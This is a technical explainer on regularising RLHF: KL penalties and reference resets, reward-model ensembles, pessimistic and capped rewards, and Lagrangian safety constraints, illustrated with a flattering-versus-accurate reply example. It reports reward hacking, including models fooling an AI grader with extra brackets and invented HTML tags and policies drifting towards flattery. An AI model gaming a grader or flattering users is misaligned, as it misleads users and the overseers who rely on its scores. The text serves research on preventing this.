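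Some developers lower β on a schedule. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, used 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. The schedule gave 2.09% better accuracy on single answers than no penalty. Without a penalty, the model's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 and its accuracy stopped improving. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20 and the model was still learning after step 100.

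The developer can also do a reference reset during training, which replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy and measures the penalty from that copy. If each round of training reaches its best policy, the exponentials multiply, and k rounds at strength β give the same final policy as one round at β/k. In the example, ten rounds at β = 5 would bring B to 0.64, and fifty rounds would bring it to 0.99. A penalty that looks strict in each round can therefore allow almost unlimited movement over many rounds.

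Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why this could be better than starting with a small β. A fixed penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the highest possible reward, because a strong one holds it near the reference model. But a weak penalty may not prevent what they call coverage collapse, in which the policy becomes much less likely to write the best reply even as its average reward rises. In a case they construct, the starting model writes a best reply at least one time in six, but REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, makes that reply exponentially rare and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens at any fixed β, even with exact gradients.

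Resets avoid the problem by allowing a strong penalty in each round. Huang and colleagues prove that several simplified training algorithms then reach near-optimal policies, using resources that depend on how often the starting model writes good replies. The proofs cover models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features, so they don't guarantee the same for a full language model.

A developer can also set β to zero, which removes the penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the best policy is degenerate, meaning that it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies. If the reward is pass-or-fail, all policies that always pass are then tied, however strange their other behaviour. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an objective with no reference to the starting model can also lead to catastrophic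 forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

### Early evidence: the penalty as early stopping

The best-known test of whether the penalty guards against reward-model error dates from 2022, and its result was mostly negative. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold reward model that stood in for human judges had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these, then trained language models against the smaller reward models. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

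gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The formula peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

The team set β to zero in all but one of these experiments. In that one, they varied β and fixed the policy and reward model sizes at 1.2 billion parameters. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. A larger β made the policy settle closer to the reference model, but stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same gold score. The penalty raised the learned reward at each distance, but this only widened its gap from the gold score.

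This conflicts with Lambert, who writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. The 2022 result doesn't settle the matter, because the paper's lead author, answering questions online as leogao, was less confident in it than in the paper's other findings. The result was sensitive to training settings, although it had also appeared in other environments.

The 2022 paper also cautions against treating KL as a measure of safety. Some changes increase KL without affecting either score, while very small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially. In the business-plan example, moving B from 40% to 64% of replies takes a KL of only 0.12, and a shift of similar size towards flattery would take a similarly small KL. Lambert reports that researchers do watch KL closely during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

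### Resets and gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with a similar design in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, comparing a fixed penalty against resets every 200 steps, and used a separate gold reward model to judge the summaries. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each trained model's summary to a reference summary.

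| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a great deal in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. The team tuned β for both methods. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

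On the smaller Pythia model, resets worked better than any smaller fixed β the team tried, so they appear to do more than weaken the penalty. Lowering β to β/k in round k while keeping the original reference model beat a constant β but did worse than resets. The learned reward reached similar levels with resets at β = 0.3 and without them at β = 0.06 once the formula predicted that the two would match, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

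Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. They argue that reward hacking, such as using an odd format that can fool a judge, tends to happen at sharp peaks, where a tiny change in the model produces a large change in reward. Long training within each round moves the policy towards flatter regions, where they found that the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately.

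They then tried to reach flat regions directly by penalising the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the model's parameters change. The objective becomes

J(π) − γ ‖∇J(π)‖²

where ∇J is the gradient and γ is a new coefficient. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In their mathematics runs, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds that the model spent writing replies.

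GPT-4.1 Nano compared the trained models' replies to general instructions with reference replies. A 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons after training with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. The order of the last two reversed when the team repeated the whole procedure with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its most accurate reward model, with resets winning 42.4% and gradient regularisation 40.2%.

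The most informative experiment used school mathematics problems and varied the source of the correctness reward. In one version, a program compared the answer with the known solution, while in the other, a small language model was given the solution and graded the answer. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, AI judge | 1.5B, AI judge |
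| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the AI judge supplied the reward and there was no penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The team saw models fooling the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the collapse. When the program supplied the reward, the same kind of penalty made the smaller model clearly worse and left the larger one about the same. The team didn't tune β for these runs, so a smaller value might have reduced accuracy less.

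Gradient regularisation can also change how the model balances several rewards, even when their weights stay the same. Without it, the smaller model concentrated on the formatting reward, which was easier to earn. Adding it improved accuracy and made formatting slightly worse. However, a reward model can be wrong across a wide, flat region, and gradient regularisation could steer the policy there. The supporting theory also assumes continuous actions, while language models choose from a fixed list of tokens.

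### What recent reasoning models do

Developers who train models to reason about mathematics or code have often dropped the penalty. The usual explanation is that a program checks the answers, so there is less reward-model error to guard against, and that long chains of reasoning look very different from anything the starting model wrote. *AGPO* (2026) compared β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition was 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5%, and zero also gave the best single-attempt accuracy on four other tests. But without the penalty, performance declined noticeably over hundreds of training steps. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about time or admit they couldn't, also got slightly better results with β at 0.01 than at 0.04.

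Other developers vary β. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training a large open model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. DeepSeek found that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. In a mixed run like this, setting β separately for each domain also means deciding where to preserve the reference model's behavior most.

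Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three of the procedures in turn to train the trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero*. They first set β to 0.0001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps so that it stayed relevant as the policy improved. They then trained the original model on shortened versions of the best solutions. In the training that followed, they removed the penalty because they considered the new model a strong enough starting point and didn't want to restrict exploration.

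They kept the penalty at first because the software that wrote the replies and the software that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities, a problem that had little to do with human preferences. In a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, training stayed stable with the penalty, but removing it let this discrepancy grow until entropy collapsed and the reward crashed.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in GRPO models trained from scratch. When rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task, removing the penalty made errors increase during training. That penalty measured distance from a recent copy of the policy, so it limited how fast the policy changed without preserving any original behaviour.

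### A safeguard and a preference for old habits

*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives two purposes for the penalty, limiting overoptimisation and preserving desirable characteristics of the reference model. These purposes can call for different values of β.

The penalty should give the most protection when the reward is easiest to fool. The mathematics experiment supports this, since the penalty protected the larger model when the judge was easy to fool and didn't help when a program checked the answers. There is weaker evidence that the protection against errors comes from staying close to the *original* model. Early stopping did as well as the penalty in 2022, and resets, which abandon the original model, did better in most of the 2026 summarisation runs. A developer who mainly wants protection from errors can also lower the learned reward wherever the reward model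 is uncertain.

The argument that β acts as a preference for existing behaviour rests mainly on the formula. At β = 5, the flattering reply stays more common than the accurate one even though neither reward is flawed. The smaller model's drop from 52.1% to 44.2% on program-checked mathematics is consistent with this, because the penalty held it closer to a model that got 3% of answers right. None of these experiments measured whether a large β preserves a particular fault such as flattery, so the size of that effect in real chatbots is unknown.

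Existing behaviour may also be worth keeping. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fluency, following instructions and a sense of which replies are reasonable among the things a reference model supplies. If earlier training taught the model to avoid insulting people and no current reward covers insults, the KL penalty is the only term in the objective that discourages them, and setting β to zero removes it.

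Reviewers can test this on the same conflict cases they use for w. For each case, the developer samples many replies from the reference model, counts how often each kind appears, and multiplies the log odds by β. For the business plan at β = 0.5, the flattering reply gets a bonus of 0.2 points, which is small enough for B to win at w = 2. If the developer uses resets, the calculation must use the original model and the accumulated strength β/k, because a low KL from last week's copy doesn't show that the policy is still close to the model people originally tested.

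## Holding back the learned reward where it is unreliable

The KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including ones people would like. Developers can also protect against reward-model errors with reward-model regularisation, which changes the learned reward itself so that it counts for less where they trust it least.

When the learned reward is the only reward, some of these changes don't affect which reply scores highest. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to put replies in the right order, so any transformation that keeps the order should be good enough. In a weighted sum, the size of the gap between the replies' learned rewards also matters, because the accuracy check has to outweigh it. For the business plan, shrinking the learned gap between A and B from 1.5 to 0.5 has the same effect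 on the ranking as tripling w.

### Caps and log-sigmoids

The simplest method is to cap the score at some level c, replacing r with min(r, c). The policy then gains nothing by raising the score past c. This helps because extreme scores are often a sign that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. With a cap of 1, A's score falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and B wins at any w above 0.5. With a cap of 0.5 or lower, A and B tie on learned reward, so B wins at any positive w. However, a cap also removes any real differences in quality between outputs that score above it.

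Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a smoother version:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and r_ref is the score of a reference reply to the same prompt. Well below r_ref, the transformed score u rises almost one for one with r. Above r_ref it flattens out, and it never exceeds zero. The formula comes from a short derivation:

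1. Call a reply good if a person would prefer it to the reference reply, which has probability σ(r − r_ref).
2. Aim for a policy that writes each reply with a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × P(good)^(1/β). At β = 1, this is what the reference model would write if it kept only its good replies.
3. Match this to the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(u/β). The two agree when u = log P(good).

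Suppose 99% of people would prefer one reply to the reference, and 99.9% would prefer a second reply to the reference. At β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second reply relative to the first by about 10, although few people would notice the difference between the two. The transformed reward multiplies those odds by 1.01.

In the business plan example, if the reference reply scores 0, A's transformed score is −0.13 and B's is −0.47. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.35, so B wins at any w above 0.35. Transformed scores can't exceed zero, so even the most popular flattering reply can lead B by only 0.47, and at w = 0.5 no misleading reply can beat B. With the raw reward, w = 0.5 would have been far too low to overcome A's lead of 1.5.

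The threshold depends heavily on the reference reply:

| Score of the reference reply | A | B | B wins if w is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.13 | −0.47 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.31 | −0.97 | 0.66 |
| 3 | −1.31 | −2.58 | 1.27 |

Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights. They say the reference values play a similar role to weights, because a reward with a low reference value levels off early and training then concentrates on the others. They found that using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than not transforming the reward. A learned score has no natural zero, so the reference has to come from actual replies.

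If judgments of two qualities are independent, the sum of their transformed rewards is the log-probability that a reply is good in both respects, because adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities. Suppose one reply beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% and 99% of the time. Both replies have the same total raw reward, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1.

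If the accuracy check gave probabilities, a developer could treat it the same way, and its weight would then depend on how confident it was. If it gave A a 5% chance of being accurate and B a 95% chance, the logarithms would differ by 2.9 and B would win easily without any w. At 45% and 55%, they would differ by only 0.2, and A would win.

To test the method, the team trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, with one reward model for each quality. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. A reply counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better even when the policy had moved so little from the starting model that it had hardly begun to exploit the reward models, and much better when the policy had moved further. A larger reward model trained on the same preference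 data scored the replies, so it may have missed errors it shared with the smaller ones.

### Averaging reward models and subtracting their disagreement

Caps and log-sigmoids limit high scores regardless of how reliable they are. An ensemble of several reward models trained for the same task can show which scores are doubtful. Developers typically train the models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models should give similar scores where the data are sufficient to determine the reward, but their scores may differ widely elsewhere.

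Suppose three reward models score A at 1, 2 and 3, and B at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The averages are still 2.0 and 0.5. Below, μ is the average score and s is the population standard deviation across the three models.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | B wins if w is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | μ | 2.000 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| Average minus disagreement | μ − s | 1.184 | 0.418 | 0.77 |
| Average minus half the variance | μ − 0.5s² | 1.667 | 0.497 | 1.17 |
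| Worst case | lowest score | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.60 |

Unlike the other three rules, the variance rule is sensitive to the units of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the other thresholds but raises this one only from 1.17 to 1.68.

The worst-case rule also requires the models to share a zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the third model's scores does not change its predictions about people's choices, but it raises the worst-case threshold from 0.6 to 2.4. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to reward-model training that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

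Early evidence for ensembles was encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five small reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, flipping 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They first tested the ensembles with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With these noisy labels, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the worst-case and variance rules showed none, even with 12,500 replies per prompt.

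The second was reinforcement learning, where the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with little loss in gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and the result was noticeably worse. An ensemble can therefore also let the developer use a smaller β, which ties the policy less tightly to the reference model's behaviour.

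Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Ensembles were more diverse and more effective when their members had different pretraining. When the researchers used the largest reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble that had different pretraining.

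But no ensemble could correct an error that all its members shared. About 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data were in list format, compared with about half of the policy's replies after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that is consistent with both studies. If the reward models' errors are independent and average to zero, training on the mean of n models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training instead approaches the best policy for the biased reward. The paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

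The same paper shows why uncorrected errors matter most when β is small. Under the best policy, overrating a reply by one point multiplies its odds by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

This limits how much an ensemble can do about flattery. If labelers consistently preferred flattering replies, all three reward models might score A at 2.0. Their disagreement would then be zero, and subtracting it would leave the threshold at about 1.6, slightly higher than before. Only the accuracy check would still count against A.

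### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can also look for overrated replies directly and train the reward model to lower their scores. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model to minimise

V_r(best-of-n) − V_r(reference) + κL(r)

The first term is the average score of replies chosen by best-of-n sampling under the current reward model r, and the second is the average score of replies from a reference policy. L(r) is r's error in predicting people's recorded choices, and κ is its weight. At each step, the policy finds the replies that r scores highest, and training lowers those scores relative to the reference replies. The last term keeps scores from falling where the human comparisons support them.

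The team trained one-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model then compared their summaries with human-written ones. The table shows how often it judged the trained model's summary better, with the KL distance from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
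| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic reward model avoided the terrible summaries that the ordinary one led to. But its 40.8% was hardly better than the 40.2% from an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty rather than improving on it. Pessimism had a clearer lead in writing positive film reviews, where 98.3% of its output was positive, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary method with a KL penalty. Both tasks are narrow, and neither tests whether a chatbot keeps the good behavior that a KL penalty would have preserved.

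No simple formula gives the new exchange rate, because fine-tuning changes the scores of different replies by different amounts. If it lowered A's score to 1.4 and left B's at 0.5, the threshold for w would fall to 0.9. If the data contained many comparisons in which people chose flattery, the last term would keep A's score high. The developer has to score the conflict cases again after fine-tuning, and κ becomes another setting that affects which reply wins.

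### Penalising text unlike the training data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, penalise replies that differ from those in the reward model's training data. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in that data. During training, the algorithm estimates the value of each token the policy might write:

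- If the data support the token, meaning that its predicted probability is above zero, its value is the usual one, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.
- If they don't, its value is the lowest possible.

The reasoning is that once part of a reply is unfamiliar, everything after it is unfamiliar too, and the reward model's errors build up. In the paper's experiments, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the policy's replies stayed within supported text and 58.1% when they didn't.

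The experiments compared the new method with five others, including a KL penalty and two ensemble rules, by training a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against reward models of three sizes. The learned reward rose under every method. The gold score eventually fell under most of them, but under the new method it kept rising and ended highest. The policy could also safely move further from its starting point than it could under a KL penalty, because the new method restricts only unfamiliar text.

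Dai and colleagues defer training with several reward models to future work, and adding a hand-written rule would raise a similar problem. If the lowest value applies to the total reward, a single unsupported phrase in the blunt reply B would cancel its credit for accuracy, however large w is. If it applies only to the learned reward and is −3, w must be above 5 for B to beat A. Because a language model gives nearly every token some small probability, a working version also needs a cutoff, which determines how unusual a reply can be before it loses.

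### Correcting errors or changing priorities

Developers usually present these methods as ways to correct errors, and some of the discount does correct errors. If the reward model picks the better of two unfamiliar replies only 58% of the time, and nothing else is known about the pair, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a reward gap of 0.32. At 76%, the gap would be 1.15. Shrinking gaps to match the reward model's accuracy keeps them from being larger than that accuracy justifies. Giving every unfamiliar reply the lowest value does more than correct errors, because it also discards useful information from a reward model that, at 58%, is still better than chance.

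Even a well-judged discount shrinks the learned gap, so the written rules decide more cases at the same w. This is an improvement for the business plan if the accuracy check is sound. But rules can miss things too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that checks on final answers ignore how a model reached them, which encourages guessing and made-up reasoning. A case that is unfamiliar to the learned reward may also be one that the rule's writer didn't foresee.

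The uncertainty discount does the most harm when people have a clear preference that rarely appears in the data. Suppose a patient asks about a terminal diagnosis, and the reward model scores a gentle reply 1.0 point above one that lists every survival statistic. The accuracy check gives the gentle reply 0.8 and the list 1. At w = 2, the check favours the list by 0.4 points, which is less than the learned lead, so the gentle reply wins. But if the data contain too few such conversations for the reward models to score the replies consistently, and the discount cuts the learned lead to 0.3, the list wins even if nearly everyone prefers the gentle reply.

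An ensemble's disagreement doesn't show whether labels are scarce or people are divided. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels but kept the number of comparisons the same, the reward models disagreed much more from the start.

The discount can also work against the rule, because it lowers the score of whichever reply is unfamiliar. Labelers may have seen plenty of flattery and very little blunt criticism. Suppose all three reward models score the flattering reply, A, at 2.0 but score the blunt reply, B, at −1, 0.5 and 2. The averages are still 2.0 and 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves A at 2.0 and lowers B to −0.72, so B now needs a w above 2.72 to win. At w = 2, the discount therefore makes A win instead of B. The effect resembles that of a large β, except that the discount favours what was common in the comparison data rather than what the reference model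 tended to write.

A reviewer can find these cases by scoring every conflict case with and without the discount, then reading the ones where the winner changes. If people readily agree on the better reply and the discount makes the other one win, the developer should collect more comparisons of that kind before changing w. The test must use the same scores as training. For instance, if the algorithm applies a log-sigmoid and then normalises each reward separately, the threshold for a group containing only A and B returns to 1, and the log-sigmoid has no effect on the result.

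## Replacing a weight with a constraint

The threshold for w changes whenever a developer retrains the reward model, discounts its scores or adjusts how the algorithm normalises them, so the developer has to recalculate it each time. The developer can instead specify the result the weight was meant to produce, such as accurate replies at least 90% of the time, and let the training algorithm find the weight.

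### From a target to a weight

A constrained decision problem has one quantity to maximise and one or more limits to respect. For the business plan, it could be:

maximise E[r] subject to E[h] ≥ 0.9

The accuracy check h is either 0 or 1, so its average is the share of replies that pass. The constraint threshold is 0.9.

The usual way to solve this is to write the Lagrangian, a weighted sum whose weight can move:

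L(π, λ) = E[r] + λ(E[h] − 0.9)

The weight λ (lambda) is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it can't be negative. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it, in repeated rounds:

1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. The algorithm improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r + λh as the reward.
3. The algorithm measures the pass rate and replaces λ with max(0, λ + α(0.9 − pass rate)), where α is a step size.

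Within a round, λ does the same job as w. Between rounds, it rises if too few replies pass and falls if more pass than necessary. If the policy would meet the threshold without the accuracy check, λ falls to zero and the check stops affecting training.

Let p be the share of replies that are B, the accurate one. The average learned reward is 2.0 − 1.5p and the pass rate is p. Without a KL penalty, the Lagrangian is

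L = 2.0 − 1.5p + λ(p − 0.9) = 0.65 + (p − 0.9)(λ − 1.5)

When λ is below 1.5, the policy gains by writing more flattery, so the pass rate drops and λ rises. When λ is above 1.5, the policy gains by writing more accurate replies, and λ falls once the pass rate exceeds 90%. The two balance only at λ = 1.5 and p = 0.9, so λ settles at the point of indifference without anyone calculating it. The policy then writes B 90% of the time and earns an average learned reward of 0.65, the most it can earn at that pass rate.

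If a new reward model doubles every learned score, the gap between the replies becomes 3 and the multiplier settles at 3. The policy still writes B 90% of the time, whereas with a fixed w of 2 it would switch to flattering every time.

No fixed weight singles out this 90% mixture, because without a KL penalty a weighted sum never prefers a mixture to both A and B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) studies which goals a single reward can express, and attributes failures of this kind partly to violations of a rule called independence. If B is better than A, the rule requires that replacing some A with B always improves a mixture. Every weighted sum obeys this rule, but a constraint can break it. Under the 90% constraint, always writing B is better than always writing A. Yet writing A 10% of the time is better than always writing B, because both policies meet the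 threshold and the mixture earns more learned reward.

### Reading the multiplier as a price

Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would lower the average learned reward from 0.65 to 0.635. The reward falls by 0.015 while the pass rate rises by 0.01, and the ratio of these changes, 1.5, is the value of the multiplier. Economists call such a number a shadow price, the rate at which the objective worsens as a limit is tightened.

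Reviewers can use the multiplier to check the threshold. If the learned reward still has its Bradley–Terry units, a multiplier of 1.5 means that training gives up a reply that 82% of people would pick in order to pass the accuracy check. If the multiplier had settled at 6, training would be giving up replies that the reward model predicts 99.75% of people would pick. A multiplier that high might mean that the threshold is too strict or that the check is failing acceptable replies.

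In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a multiplier, λ, without retraining the language model. In one version of their method, the model writes several replies, and the method picks the one with the highest helpfulness score minus λ times a harm score. They prove that, under the best policy with a KL penalty, the average harm score never rises as λ rises, so a developer can find λ by binary search.

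The same search works for the business plan. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the reference model writes B 40% of the time, as before:

| Multiplier tried | Share of replies that are B |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 99% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 2.5 | 83% |
| 2.8 | 90% |

With a KL penalty, a fixed weight of 2.8 does produce the 90% mixture, because the penalty keeps the policy from putting everything on one reply. But 2.8 is right only for this β, reference model and reward model. If the learned scores doubled, a weight of 2.8 would give B only 31% of the time. So a multiplier that a developer finds once and then freezes is as fragile as any other weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that the calibration may be off if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set.

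### Stopping each reward where it stops helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested constraints on a reward with one hand-written part and one learned part. They trained GPT-2 to produce the next line of human dialogues from the DailyDialog dataset. The hand-written part was METEOR, a formula that compares the model's line with the real one by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The learned part was a classifier that sorts lines by intent, such as informing or asking a question. It gave 1 point if the model's line matched the real one's intent and 0 otherwise. The classifier predicts categories rather than preferences, but the problem of weighting the two parts is the same.

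To choose the thresholds, the team first trained models on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score. In both cases, as the reward increased, the score rose and then fell after a turning point the team calls a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best stopping point for one can depend on the other, so the team fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. They used the reward values at its peak as the thresholds, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

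They then compared several ways of using those numbers:

| Training goal | Limits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise a fixed weighted sum | A target for KL only | Worse than the two best constrained methods |
| Minimise the squared distance from both thresholds, with fixed weights | None | Worse than the two best constrained methods |
| Stay close to the reference model | Both rewards at or above their thresholds | Among the two best |
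| Stay close to the reference model | Both rewards equal to their thresholds | Among the two best, and slightly ahead at the end |
| Maximise a fixed weighted sum | Both rewards at or below their thresholds | Unstable, and worse than the two best |

Both of the best methods prioritize staying close to the reference model. When a reward must equal its threshold, its multiplier can become negative, so training lowers the reward if it exceeds the threshold.

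Each method ran for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. The comparison with fixed weights was reasonably fair, because the team used the best weights from ten initial runs, the same number it had used to find the thresholds. In runs three times as long, with three seeds per method, the equality method was more stable than the fixed-weight method. A fixed weight that works well for one length of training can lead to overoptimisation in a longer run, while a multiplier keeps adjusting.

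The results depended on the exact thresholds. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both by 10%, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they raised both by 10%, training put too little weight on staying close to the reference model and increased the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the final score was again worse. Thresholds from the joint surface also did better than thresholds found for each reward separately.

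All of these results depend on an automatic evaluation score, which averaged three measures of overlap with the real text and three measures of diversity, weighting the two groups equally. The team picked measures that both rewards could be overoptimised against, and wasn't trying to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold rewards at chosen levels and that the levels matter, but not that people would prefer the resulting conversations. The value choice is now in the weights inside the evaluation score instead of the weights on METEOR and intent, and someone who cared more about diversity would probably have found a different peak.

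### Safe RLHF and seven fixed weights

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to chatbot safety, and most later work in the area builds on it. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their agreement was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. To give the cost a meaningful zero, the team also had the crowdworkers label each reply as safe or harmful, then placed zero at the boundary between the two. Training then maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost, plus an adjustable margin, at or below zero.

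For comparison, the team subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, trying 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the results against the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

This is suggestive, but in theory, with a KL penalty, some fixed weight should have the same best policy as the multiplier that training settles on. That weight may have been between 2 and 5, where the team tested nothing. The multiplier could still have an advantage during training, since it can weight safety heavily early on and less once the model is safe enough. Dai, Pan and colleagues did see the multiplier shrink when the model met the constraint.

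Over three rounds of training, the share of replies that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. We can't attribute the whole drop to the multiplier, because each round also added new labels, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the update for the multiplier:

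ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α λₖ J_C

J_C is a moving average of the cost relative to its limit, and k counts the updates. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The method also includes the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost, then divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ. At λ = 1.5, the learned reward has 40% of its original weight, while the KL penalty keeps its full strength. Raising λ therefore gives both the safety cost and the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, more weight relative to the learned reward.

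### Fixed penalties and held-out tests

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average misses its threshold. For the business plan, the objective would be

E[r] − λ max(0, 0.9 − E[h])

Any λ above 1.5 makes the 90% mixture the best policy. Until accuracy reaches 90%, each extra accurate reply reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the learned reward, and after that there is no penalty left to reduce. λ therefore only has to be large enough. If the learned scores doubled, a λ of 10 would still give the 90% mixture, but a λ of 2 would give constant flattery.

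It is hard to know how large λ needs to be. Pandit and colleagues prove that the average will miss its limit by no more than a chosen amount if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by that amount. With a largest reward of 2 and a tolerance of one percentage point, λ would have to be 200, which would far outweigh the learned reward whenever the pass rate fell below 90%. In practice they chose a moderate value by trying several and looking for a balance between helpfulness and safety, which is much the same way developers choose ordinary weights.

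Human evaluators compared the resulting model with a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. With ties counting as half a win, the new model won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. The team had also replaced the cost model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

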